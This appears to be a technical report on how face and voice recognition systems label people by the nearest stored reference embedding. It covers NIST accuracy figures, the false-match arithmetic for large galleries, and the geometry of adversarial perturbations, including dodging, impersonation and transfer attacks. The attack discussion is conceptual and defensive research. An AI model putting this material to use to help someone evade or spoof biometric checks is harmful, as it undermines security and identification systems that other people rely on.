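# Nearest-anchor label prediction in face and biometric recognition, and how small perturbations defeat it

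## How a system names a person by the nearest reference sample

Biometric recognition means recognising people automatically from physical or behavioural traits, such as a face, voice, fingerprint or iris. People use it to unlock phones and board aircraft, and police use it to identify faces from crime scenes. In most current face and voice systems, a neural network turns each photo or recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. The operator keeps a file of labelled reference samples, called anchors, and the system follows the nearest-anchor rule, which gives a new sample the label of the anchor whose embedding is closest.

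Naming a person by the nearest anchor works very well on ordinary photos, but a change too small for a person to notice can move a photo's embedding closer to somebody else's anchor, and the system then reports the wrong person. How serious this is depends on what the network computes and on whether the system can report that there is no match.

### One photo, from camera to decision

Suppose a traveller looks into a camera at a boarding gate. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, divides what happens next into detection, alignment, embedding, comparison and a decision. (Patrick Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, which runs the main public tests of commercial face recognition.)

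Detection finds the face in the frame and discards the background. Alignment rotates, scales and crops the face so that the eyes and mouth are in roughly the same place in every image. A common crop size in research is 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network then converts the crop into the embedding, often 512 numbers. Training has moved the embeddings of the same person's photos closer together and those of different people farther apart, so the distances between embeddings carry the information about identity. No single number represents a feature such as the width of the nose.

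The system compares two embeddings and computes a single similarity score. It declares a match if the score reaches a threshold, which the system's owner sets as a matter of policy. Real products also check image quality, and can ask for another photo if it is poor. They also check for attacks, such as a printed picture held up to the lens.

Biometric standards call the stored form of an anchor a template, and engineers use "template", "feature vector" and "embedding" to mean much the same thing. The new sample is the probe. The whole set of anchors is the gallery, which NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines as templates plus any information the operator has attached to them. That information need not be a name. NIST's example gallery includes one face labelled "Bob on LinkedIn" and another labelled as an unknown person seen in London on 7 July 2005.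 The system finds a similar photo and reports its label, so a wrong label produces a wrong answer even when the face match is perfect.

Voice systems follow the same plan, but software usually first converts the raw waveform into acoustic features, which summarise how the sound's energy spreads over frequencies from moment to moment. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes three phases. Developers first train a background model on tens of thousands of recordings from thousands of speakers. At enrolment, the model maps a new customer's voice to an embedding, which the system stores. At recognition, the system embeds the incoming voice and scores it against the stored one. Some voice systems compute this score with probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, a statistical model that itself needs training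 on voices. Others use plain cosine similarity, as face systems generally do, and the geometry below applies exactly only to those.

### The rule as a formula

Write f for the network, which takes an image and returns an embedding. The gallery holds anchors a₁, …, aₘ with labels c₁, …, cₘ. For a probe z, the rule is:

k = arg minⱼ ‖f(aⱼ) − f(z)‖, and the predicted label is cₖ

Here "arg min" means the index j at which the distance is smallest. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) states the rule in this form and breaks ties at random. Deep metric learning means training a network so that the distances between its outputs reflect how similar the inputs are. People use it to verify faces, search for similar images and detect phishing pages that imitate real sites.

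Like most face systems, theirs scales every embedding to length 1, so that all embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere. This settles what could otherwise be an awkward choice. Some engineers measure closeness by Euclidean distance (the straight line between two points), others by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). For two vectors u and v of length 1, with an angle θ between them:

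‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v = 2 − 2 cos θ

The distance falls exactly when the cosine rises, so the two measures rank a gallery identically and choose the same nearest anchor. Thresholds can also be converted, so a cosine of at least 0.5 is equivalent to a distance of at most 1. If the vectors aren't scaled to unit length, the rankings can differ, because a long vector pointing in exactly the same direction as the probe can be farther from it than a short one pointing slightly off.

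In a made-up example, a probe of Anna has cosine similarity 0.62 with Anna's anchor and 0.31 with Boris's, the next best in the gallery. The corresponding distances are 0.87 and 1.17, so the system labels the probe "Anna". The probe's margin is the distance to the nearest wrong anchor minus the distance to the nearest right one, which is 0.30 here. To change the label, an attacker has to push the margin below zero.

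### Where the rule came from

Nearest-neighbour classification is much older than face recognition by computer at any useful accuracy. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart, in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967), proved that with enough labelled examples its error rate is at most twice the lowest error rate that any method could reach. More exactly, if there are M classes and the lowest possible error rate is R\*, then in the limit the nearest-neighbour error R satisfies:

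R\* ≤ R ≤ R\* (2 − M R\* / (M − 1))

This is a striking guarantee for a method that uses only the nearest example and fits no model. But the proof requires the number of labelled examples to grow without limit, so that the nearest one ends up arbitrarily close to the probe, and a face gallery often holds a single photo per person. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to face systems, whose accuracy depends on a good distance measure. Since 1967, researchers have mostly improved the distance measure and barely changed the rule.

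Raw pixel values are a poor basis for comparing faces because images of two people under the same lamp can easily differ less than images of one person under two lamps. In *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (1991), Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland compressed the pixels before comparing faces. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which a set of face images varied most, called "eigenfaces", and described each face by its coordinates along the first few. A new face got the label of the closest known face in these coordinates. On about 2,500 images of 16 people, they reported roughly 96% correct answers when the lighting varied, 85% when the head turned and 64% when the size of the face changed. A weakness of the method is that principal component analysis keeps whatever varies most, whether or not it helps identify the person.

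The way out was to learn the distance from labelled photos. Florian Schroff, Dmitry Kalenichenko and James Philbin of Google did this in *FaceNet* (2015), with a network that outputs 128 numbers. Each training example is a triplet: a photo x, a second photo p of the same person, and a photo n of somebody else. The triplet loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

L = max(0, ‖f(x) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(n)‖² + α)

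The loss is zero once the stranger's photo, n, is farther from x than the same person's photo, p, by at least α in squared distance (FaceNet used 0.2). Until then, training moves p closer to x and n farther away. Panum and colleagues use the same loss with plain distances instead of squared ones. FaceNet was trained on more than 100 million photos of about 8 million people and scored 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of web photos where the task is to decide whether two pictures show the same person.

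Triplets are fiddly to train with. Most random ones already satisfy the condition and teach the network nothing, so developers have to hunt for hard ones. Jiankang Deng and colleagues avoided the hunt in *ArcFace* (2019). Their method gives each person in the training set a direction on the sphere, which it learns along with the network, and it trains the network to classify every photo among those directions. The classification comes with a handicap. If θ_y is the angle between a photo's embedding and the direction of the right person, the loss adds a fixed angle m to it before taking the cosine:

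L = −log [ exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) / ( exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s cos θ_j) ) ]

The other angles θ_j belong to the other people in the training set, and s is a scale factor. Deng and colleagues used s = 64 and m = 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. Because of the handicap, a photo that is merely closer to the right direction than to the wrong ones still produces a large loss, so training keeps tightening each person's cluster. After training, developers discard the directions and keep the network. Angular-margin losses are now a standard choice in face recognition research, and many published attacks target networks trained with them.

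In this report, "anchor" always means a stored reference sample with a known label. Papers on the triplet loss use the word differently, calling x the "anchor", p the "positive" and n the "negative". That anchor is a training photo's role for one step, unrelated to the gallery, and the same photo may be a negative in the next step. Panum and colleagues use the word in both senses in the same paper. "Margin" also has two meanings. The margins α and m are constants that a developer picks before training, while the margin of a probe is a gap measured afterwards. Training with m = 0.5 does not guarantee a margin of any particular size for a new face.

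### Adding people without retraining

An ordinary image classifier has one output for each class, so adding a class means changing the network and training it again. An embedding network has no built-in list of people, so the operator can enrol somebody by running one photo through f and storing the result with a label. Panum and colleagues define the reference set as separate from the training set, and its classes may be ones that never occurred in training. Chen and colleagues make the same point about voice recognition, where a bank's customers need not have been among the speakers used to train the model.

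This is why one company can sell the same network to an airline and a police force. The approach assumes that a distance learned on one set of faces carries over to other faces. It mostly does, but NIST finds that it carries over unevenly, and attributes the large differences in false matches between groups partly to training data that lacked diversity.

The same property gives an attacker more possible targets. The system can misidentify a person as anyone in the gallery at the time, and the network's developer cannot know in advance who that will be.

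### Verification, identification and the answer "nobody"

In verification, a person claims an identity and the system compares the probe with that one person's anchor. Examples include unlocking a phone and passing through a passport gate that compares a live face with the photo in the passport's chip. Because there is only one anchor, the system doesn't search for the nearest one and only checks whether the match meets a threshold.

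In identification the system searches a gallery. Chen and colleagues divide this task in two. Closed-set identification assumes that the person is in the gallery and returns the best match, which is the nearest-anchor rule and nothing else. Open-set identification returns the best match only if its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects the probe as a stranger. (They also distinguish a closed-set variant with no enrolment at all, in which the system can name only the speakers from its training set. That is an ordinary classifier.)

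The arg min in the formula always selects an anchor, so without a threshold the system returns a name even for a person who isn't in the gallery. NIST notes that if the person is absent and the search returns a fixed number of candidates regardless of score, every candidate is wrong and the false positive rate is 100%. Police forces have traditionally searched this way, with a human reviewer sorting through the list. An automated boarding gate has no such reviewer, so it needs a threshold.

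Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed matches. In one-to-one comparison, the false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between samples of the same person that it rejects. In a database search, the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who aren't in the database that return at least one candidate above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that fail to return that person above the threshold.

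The scores are meaningful only within the algorithm that produced them. NIST warns that they are not probabilities of a match and that their range can change even between versions of one product. Grother compares the scores that different algorithms gave two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave the pair 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, since fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score as high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the same pair 0.562, but this was a failed match because about 1 in 500 pairs of strangers would score as high.

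### A false match rate of one in a million, and a gallery of a million

Apple says Face ID, the face unlock on its phones, has a false match rate of about one in a million, with higher odds for twins, siblings and children under 13. That rate is reassuring for unlocking one phone but much less so for searching a gallery.

Take a false match rate of p = 10⁻⁶ and a gallery of N = 1,000,000 people, and search for someone who is not in it. The system has to reject every one of a million strangers correctly. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that it does so is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the chance of at least one false match is:

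1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

At a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, nearly two in three searches of a million-person gallery produce a false match. At the same threshold, the share is 0.1% for a gallery of 1,000 and 9.5% for a gallery of 100,000. With 12 million people in the gallery, a false match is almost certain. To reduce the share for the million-person gallery to one search in a thousand, the operator would need a false match rate of about one in a billion per comparison.

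Even a small gallery can produce frequent false matches if the number of searches is large. NIST's example is a stadium watchlist, where a system may check tens of thousands of people a day, nearly all of whom are not on the list. With 1,000 names on the list, 20,000 visitors a day and a false match rate of one in a million, the system would average about 20 false alarms a day.

NIST uses the same binomial model, with its assumption of independence, but warns that the model is wrong for some algorithms. Comparing a probe with every anchor requires about half a billion multiplications for a million anchors of 512 numbers each, so some developers build an index, such as a graph that links similar templates, and search only part of it. Others adjust every score according to the other scores in the same search. Either way, a score depends on the whole gallery as well as the two faces being compared,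 and for some of these algorithms the false positive rate stays roughly flat as the gallery grows. NIST advises testing search separately rather than extrapolating from one-to-one results.

The probe can also make false matches dependent. Grother shows that very low-resolution faces, 32 by 24 pixels in the example, can score highly against photos of the wrong people. If false matches are concentrated in a few bad probes, the million-person example still averages one per search, but more searches return none, so the chance of at least one is below 63%. N × p is an upper limit on that chance whatever the dependence, as long as p is the right average for the people in question.

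p also varies widely between groups of people. NIST reports results for one commercial algorithm at a threshold that nominally yields 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65. An operator who searched a gallery of 1,000 women from the second group for another who was not in it should expect around 14 false matches. The portraits were good quality, so bad photography does not explain the gap.

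NIST also gives a hypothetical example with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between the sexes. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery then gives a false alarm about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man who isn't in it, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery. (The 18% comes from the binomial formula; multiplying 20,000 by 1 in 100,000 gives an approximation of 20%.) NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false match rate.

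### How accurate the systems are in 2026

NIST publishes error rates in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which older papers cite as FRVT. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the agency renamed FRVT and split it into FRTE, which covers identity, and a second branch, which covers image analysis such as age estimation.

The most recent one-to-one figures come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary of NIST's results as of 19 October 2026. Neurotechnology is a vendor that takes part in the tests, but the summary also gives the best result from any other developer and the median. NIST's table at that date listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers, though not every developer has a result for every type of image. Each row below gives the share of genuine pairs that the algorithm missed at a fixed false match rate.

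| Images compared | False match rate | Misses, best | Misses, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, heads turned 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
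| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Twelve years of ageing and a half-turned head now barely affect the best algorithms. Even the best algorithm still misses about 1 in 30 genuine pairs on kiosk photos, because nobody supervises the capture, people look down at the screen, and the camera sometimes cuts off part of the face. The gap between the best and median algorithms matters just as much to a buyer, and on border photos it is a factor of 17. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes Iris ID's first entry, which ranked 112th on border photos and missed 1.08% of genuine pairs, nearly four times as many as the October leader. Mugshots taken a short time apart are easier to match. In a report card that NIST (2026) generated on 6 November, the most accurate algorithms missed fewer than 1 in 1,000 such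 pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000.

The latest error rate for searches comes from a vendor, NEC (2026), which cited NIST's report of 13 February 2026 in announcing a rate of 0.06% on still images with 12 million people in the gallery. NEC ranked first for searches with a threshold, so the figure is presumably the share of people present in the gallery whom the search failed to return. NEC did not state the accompanying false positive rate, which is the other half of the trade-off. On 13 August IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top result in the newest round of the same test, so NEC may have lost first place.

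These numbers fit the results of Grother's own trial. The trial placed Grother's 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people and searched for it with earlier and later photos, using ten algorithms. A 2014 photo with the head turned 90 degrees still returned the portrait as the top match, with a high score. Grother lists very poor image quality, ageing over long periods, children and injury as remaining difficulties. Identical twins are also a problem, because comparing one twin with the other often gives a score above the threshold.

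A false match rate measures how often the network wrongly matches photos of two different people. It is calculated from photos that nobody has tampered with, so it puts no upper limit on how often an attacker can cause a false match.

### The vocabulary of attacks

A perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to an input x, so that the system receives x + δ. Researchers define "small" by choosing a way to measure the size of δ and a maximum size ε, called the budget.

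The most common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, written L∞. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Panum and colleagues' budget of ε = 0.01 allows each value to move by about 2.5 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255, popular in other work, allows 8 steps. The L2 measure is the length of δ as a vector, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The two measures are hard to compare at a glance. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 6.1. Some attacks instead limit the area that may change, as with a sticker or a pair of glasses. In audio, L∞ limits the change to each sample of the waveform. All these budgets only roughly approximate what a person would notice, since a faint pattern that shows on a smooth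 cheek disappears in hair.

An attacker may want the system to miss the right person, which is called dodging, or to report a chosen other person, which is called impersonation. Panum and colleagues define the corresponding attacks on the nearest-anchor rule as minimisation problems. An untargeted attack uses the smallest perturbation δ for which the label of x + δ differs from the label of x. A targeted attack uses the smallest δ for which x + δ receives another chosen label t. The targeted attack never needs a smaller δ than the untargeted one, because any δ that produces t also changes the original label.

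In deployed systems, thresholds and candidate lists affect what counts as a successful attack. To pass verification, an impersonator only has to push the score with the claimed person's anchor over the threshold, even if another anchor is closer. In open-set identification, the target's anchor must also be the nearest. Someone dodging an open-set search can make another anchor score higher than the right one, or lower every score below the threshold so that the system returns no match. A search that returns eight candidates for human review is harder to dodge than one that returns a single name, because at least eight wrong anchors have to score higher than the right one.

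The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the embedding. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may be full scores or just a yes or no. Chen and colleagues also distinguish attackers who are unaware of the operator's defence from adaptive attackers, who know it in detail and design the perturbation around it. In their voice experiments, many defences that stopped unaware attackers failed against adaptive ones.

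An attacker who cannot access the target model may still have a similar one, since good face recognition networks are free to download. The attacker computes a perturbation on this substitute and submits the result to the real system, hoping that it works there too. A perturbation transfers if it is computed on one model and succeeds against another. The attacker can prepare it without querying the target, so limiting the number of attempts does not prevent the preparation.

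Attacks also differ in how the altered input reaches the system. Grother separates attacks in front of a trusted camera from attacks in which someone feeds a digital file into the system in the camera's place. A file keeps every pixel exactly as the attacker set it, but a perturbation shown to a camera has to survive printing, lighting, distance and head movement.

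## Why a small change can switch the nearest anchor, from 2013

Engineers who trained distances for nearest-neighbour systems in the 2000s expected the training to leave a safe gap between labels. If it pulled Anna's photos together and pushed everyone else's away, a slightly altered photo of Anna should still be closest to her anchor. Large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN), a widely used method from that decade, included this gap in its training objective, which required the squared distance from a sample to any sample with a different label to exceed the squared distance to its neighbours with the same label by at least 1. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) says this margin was meant to protect the model against small noise. *FaceNet* (2015) based its triplet loss on the same nearest-neighbour research.

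But the gap lies between embeddings, and neither loss limits how far an embedding may move when an attacker slightly changes the pixels. This was easy to overlook while people assumed that a good network gives nearly identical images nearly identical outputs.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this assumption was false. They worked with ordinary image classifiers, not face systems. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network output l, with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. An exact search was impractical, so they minimised

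c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is small when the network favours label l, and adjusted c to find a small r that still changed the label. They succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

Szegedy and colleagues' results on handwritten digits show how much the direction of a change matters. One small network misread only 1.5% of test digits, but changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, brought its accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large left the digits hardly readable, but about half still got the right label. The weak directions also partly carried over between networks trained on different data. The researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the digits and enlarged the changes computed for one of them to 0.1 per pixel. The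 other network then misread 43% of the altered digits, compared with about 3% after random noise of the same size.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that small perturbations work mainly because networks behave too much like linear functions. Earlier explanations had blamed overfitting and extreme nonlinearity. If an attacker shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises a linear score w·x, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum grows with the number of pixels, although no single pixel changes by more than ε. Shifts with random signs mostly cancel. For a face crop with 37,632 values and equal weights, the deliberate change has about 194 (√37,632) times the effect of a typical random one.

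### The regions around the anchors

A face system adds the nearest-anchor rule to such a network. Here q is the probe's embedding, and a and b are the embeddings of Anna's and Boris's anchors. Each anchor is surrounded by a region of embedding space closer to it than to any other anchor. These regions fill the whole space, so an embedding that leaves Anna's region immediately enters somebody else's.

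The boundary between a and b consists of the points at equal distance from both. It is flat, passes through the midpoint between the anchors and is perpendicular to the line joining them. To find how far q is from it, move q straight in the direction from a to b. Each unit of movement reduces the difference |q − b|² − |q − a|² by 2|a − b|, and the label switches when the difference reaches zero. The distance to the boundary is therefore:

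D = (|q − b|² − |q − a|²) / (2|a − b|)

Movement at right angles to the line from a to b has no effect on the choice between them.

For example, on a circle of radius 1, Anna's anchor could be at 0 degrees, Boris's at 60 and the probe at 20. The probe is then 0.347 from Anna's anchor and 0.684 from Boris's, and the anchors are exactly 1 apart. The formula gives a straight-line distance from the probe to the boundary of (0.468 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.174. An embedding of length 1 has to move along the circle instead, but its distance to the boundary at 30 degrees is almost the same.

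With one anchor per person, the shortest movement that changes the label is the smallest D over all the wrong anchors. The nearest wrong anchor doesn't always have the smallest D, because D also depends on |a − b|. If Anna has several anchors, the embedding must end up closer to a wrong anchor than to any of Anna's, which usually takes more movement.

### How far the embedding and the image can move safely

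There is a simpler guarantee that needs only distances the system already has. It uses the probe's margin g, which is |q − b| − |q − a| if a and b are the nearest right and wrong anchors. Suppose a perturbation moves the embedding by a distance t, from q to q′. By the triangle inequality, the right anchor is now at most t farther away, and every wrong anchor is at most t closer:

|q′ − a| ≤ |q − a| + t  and  |q′ − b| ≥ |q − b| − t

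The label can't change while the embedding moves less than half the margin g = |q − b| − |q − a|, where q is the original embedding, a is the right anchor and b is the nearest wrong anchor. If the embedding moves a distance t, the right anchor stays nearest as long as |q − a| + t < |q − b| − t, or t < g/2.

In the circle example, half the margin is 0.168, slightly less than the 0.174 to the boundary. Half the margin never overstates the safe distance, as rewriting the formula shows:

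D = ((|q − b| − |q − a|) / 2) × ((|q − b| + |q − a|) / |a − b|)

The first factor is half the difference in distance, and the second is at least 1 by the triangle inequality, so half the difference never exceeds the distance to the boundary but can be much smaller. In the earlier example, Anna's probe had cosine similarities of 0.62 and 0.31 with the two anchors. Half the difference in distance is then 0.151, but if the anchors are at right angles to each other, the boundary is 0.219 away.

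Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, proved the half-margin guarantee for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Angles obey it too, and on the circle half the margin is the exact distance to the boundary. The margin is 40 − 20 = 20 degrees, so the boundary is 10 degrees away. Koby Crammer and colleagues introduced half the margin in 2002 to study how well nearest-prototype classifiers would do on new data, and its use against attacks came much later.

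The guarantee so far covers only movement of the embedding. To turn it into one about images, let L be the network's Lipschitz constant, so that |f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L|δ| for every change δ. The embedding then moves less than half the margin whenever

|δ| < g / (2L)

and the label holds. The inequality only has to be true near the photo in question. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, state this step as a theorem and call it "somewhat trivial", which is fair. The hard part is finding a useful L.

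If the network in the circle example stretches changes tenfold in the direction of Boris's anchor, an input change of about 0.017 switches the label. Real attacks don't need such stretching, because a faint change spread over many pixels adds up to a long vector. On a face crop, a budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of about 6.1. If the network turns just one thirty-fifth of that length into movement towards Boris's anchor, the embedding moves the 0.174 needed to switch the label. An attack needs only one direction in which this happens, so it can succeed even if the network shrinks distances in nearly every direction.

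### Why nobody knows the exact stretching

Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, can stretch a change. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and the whole network can stretch a change by at most their product. For the eight layers listed, the product is about 790,000, before counting the normalisation layers. With that value of L, the half margin of 0.168 would guarantee the label only for image changes shorter than about 0.0000002, a range too small for the guarantee to be useful. A large limit does not prove that an attack exists either, as Szegedy and colleagues stressed, because the directions that successive layers stretch most need not be the same, so only a small limit is informative.

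Measuring the stretching on sample pairs has the opposite problem of underestimating the true constant. Khan and colleagues trained small networks with a penalty on stretching beyond a factor of 0.032, then compared each training image with a copy that had random noise added. The average stretch was 0.028 on handwritten digits and 0.081 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos. Both numbers are lower bounds, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so researchers who want a guarantee have to use an upper bound. Usable certificates for deep embeddings came later, starting in 2022.

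The same experiments help explain why training a network to separate people doesn't automatically make its labels safer. At the start of training on digits, the embeddings were bunched together and rarely exceeded the limit. As the network learned to tell the digits apart, the gaps between classes widened, but small input changes also began to move the embeddings farther.

Penalising the stretching can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight of the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the average stretch from 0.200 to 0.034, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78% to 67%. A smaller L also tends to shrink the margin, so g / (2L) grows less than it would if only L changed. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same embedding has L = 0 and can't recognise anyone.

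### The rule, the network and the gallery

The expression g / (2L) helps separate three causes of the weakness. The first is the nearest-anchor rule, which leaves no gap between one person's region and the next, so an embedding slightly past the halfway line gets the wrong name just as firmly as one right beside Boris's anchor. The second is the network, which determines L, and the third is the gallery, which affects g because the margin depends on who else is enrolled.

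The change needed to switch the nearest anchor also depends on who else is in the gallery. If a third person, Clara, is enrolled at 45 degrees on the circle, the boundary between Anna and Clara is at 22.5 degrees, and the probe is 0.044 from the nearest boundary instead of 0.174. An attacker who will accept any wrong name then needs to move the probe only about a quarter as far, even though Anna's photo, Anna's anchor and the network haven't changed.

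Large galleries are less dangerous than this if strangers' embeddings lie far apart. If they were spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, which is an idealisation, the best match among 1,000 strangers would have a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with the probe, and the best among a million about 0.21. For Anna's probe, which has a similarity of 0.62 to the right anchor, the margin would fall only from 0.44 to 0.38. But real embeddings cluster by age, sex and ancestry, and the high false match rates that NIST found within some groups imply that parts of the sphere are far more crowded than they would be under an even spread.

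### A threshold makes dodging easier

A system with a threshold accepts a match only if the embedding q is within a distance r of the anchor, and otherwise reports nobody. To be taken for Boris, whose anchor is b, an impersonator has to move the embedding by at least |q − b| − r. Someone avoiding recognition as Anna, whose anchor is a, has to move it by at least r − |q − a| to get out of range.

On the original circle with two anchors, a strict threshold of 0.9 in cosine similarity accepts embeddings within about 26 degrees of an anchor. Anna's range ends at about 26 degrees and Boris's begins at about 34, and the system returns no match between them. Crossing the halfway line at 30 degrees is therefore no longer enough for an embedding to match Boris.

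| Attacker's aim | Embedding movement, no threshold | Embedding movement, threshold 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the system report Boris | 0.174 | 0.247 |
| Make the system miss Anna | 0.174 | 0.102 |

The threshold makes impersonation about 40% harder and dodging about 40% easier. An operator who raises it to reduce false matches also helps people who want the system to miss them, which matters more for a watchlist than for a phone. A loose threshold may have neither effect. At a cosine of 0.5, the probe matches both anchors before anyone tampers with it, so the label still depends on which side of the halfway line the probe falls.

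Verification uses only one anchor, so the density of the gallery has no effect. An impersonator has to cover a distance of |q − b| − r, however many people the operator has enrolled.

### What theory says about nearest neighbours

Cover and Hart's 1967 guarantee concerned accuracy. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) studied how far a sample can move before its predicted label changes, as the number of labelled samples grows without limit. They considered two labels and the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a majority vote among the k closest labelled samples. The nearest-anchor rule is the case k = 1.

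Where both labels can occur at the same place, the safe distance shrinks to zero for any fixed k as the data grows. The proof fits many small, separate balls into the neighbourhood of a sample. With enough data, each ball holds at least k labelled samples. The k samples nearest a ball's centre could, by chance, all have the first label or all have the second. With enough balls, both cases almost certainly occur somewhere, so both predictions occur arbitrarily close to the original sample.

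The nearest-neighbour rule can be accurate even when an arbitrarily small change can alter any of its predictions. For example, if one label has a 5% chance everywhere in a region, the rule is right about 90.5% of the time there in the limit of infinite training data.

The theorem mostly doesn't apply to face recognition, because a photo normally shows one person, so the labels don't overlap in the way it requires. The same work proves that, given enough samples, nearest-neighbour prediction does withstand small perturbations where only one label can occur. The closest equivalents of overlapping labels in a face gallery are mislabelled anchors and identical twins. A network can also create overlap by giving different people nearly the same embedding.

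Voting among many neighbours could reduce this weakness. Yizhen Wang and colleagues proved that the rule becomes as robust as the best possible classifier if k, the number of neighbours, grows in proportion to √(d n log n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of samples. For 512 dimensions and a million samples, this comes to about 84,000 neighbours before any constant factor. No gallery has that many photos of one person, and if it has only one photo of each, at most one vote can go to the right person.

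They therefore proposed still using a single neighbour but cleaning the data first. Their algorithm keeps samples whose labels agree confidently with everything within a distance r, then discards as few of the others as possible so that no two remaining samples with different labels are within r of each other. If a test point is within τ of one of the confident samples, its predicted label stays the same under any change of up to r − 2τ.

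On a two-dimensional synthetic set and on shellfish measurements, the cleaned data gave better accuracy under attack than the original data at every attack size. On images of the digits 1 and 7, the cleaned data gave slightly lower accuracy for small attacks and higher accuracy for large ones. A border agency can't use the method as it stands, because it can't remove a passport holder from its data for looking too much like another.

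In these tests, perturbations computed on a neural network changed many pixels that were dark in both 1s and 7s. Brightening such a pixel moves the image away from the samples of both classes, so the nearest neighbour often stayed the same. The attack aimed directly at the nearest-neighbour rule instead added a faint horizontal stroke, or the faint outline of a 7, to a 1.

### Learned distances can be less safe than plain ones

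In 2020 two groups studied a case simple enough to solve exactly, where the embedding is a linear function of the input. The distance is then a Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y), with M = GᵀG

This is the ordinary distance after multiplying every input by the matrix G, so G acts as a network with one linear layer. LMNN learns this kind of distance.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, and Yang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning*, both derived the distance from an input x to the boundary between a right sample a and a wrong sample b. Here all three are inputs, not embeddings:

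D_input = (d(x, b)² − d(x, a)²) / (2|M(a − b)|)

The numerator is the gap that LMNN enlarges. The denominator measures how strongly the learned distance changes as the input moves along the line from a to b. Multiplying M by 100 multiplies both by 100, so the safe distance does not change. A training method can thus reach a unit margin by stretching everything, without making any input safer. Scaling embeddings to length 1, as face systems do, prevents this uniform stretching, but the network can still stretch some directions more than others.

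For example, suppose x is at (0, 0), a right sample is at (0, 1) and a wrong one is at (0.3, 0). Under plain distance, the wrong sample is nearest. A learned distance that stretches the first coordinate tenfold corrects the error, because the wrong sample is now 3 away and the right one is still 1 away. The margin is 2, but an input change of only 0.133 is enough to bring the wrong label back. This is consistent with the half-margin guarantee. Half the margin divided by the greatest stretch is 1/10, so no change smaller than 0.1 can switch the label.

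Lu Wang and colleagues then measured how common the problem was. For a single nearest neighbour, they found the smallest successful change exactly, by solving a convex optimisation problem for each wrong-label sample that they couldn't rule out more cheaply. No stronger attack on these classifiers can exist. These are their results on handwritten digits:

| Distance | Errors, unaltered | Errors, L2 change up to 0.5 | Errors, L2 change up to 1.0 |
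| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Euclidean | 3.3% | 11.2% | 27.4% |
| Neighbourhood components analysis | 2.5% | 14.0% | 45.2% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
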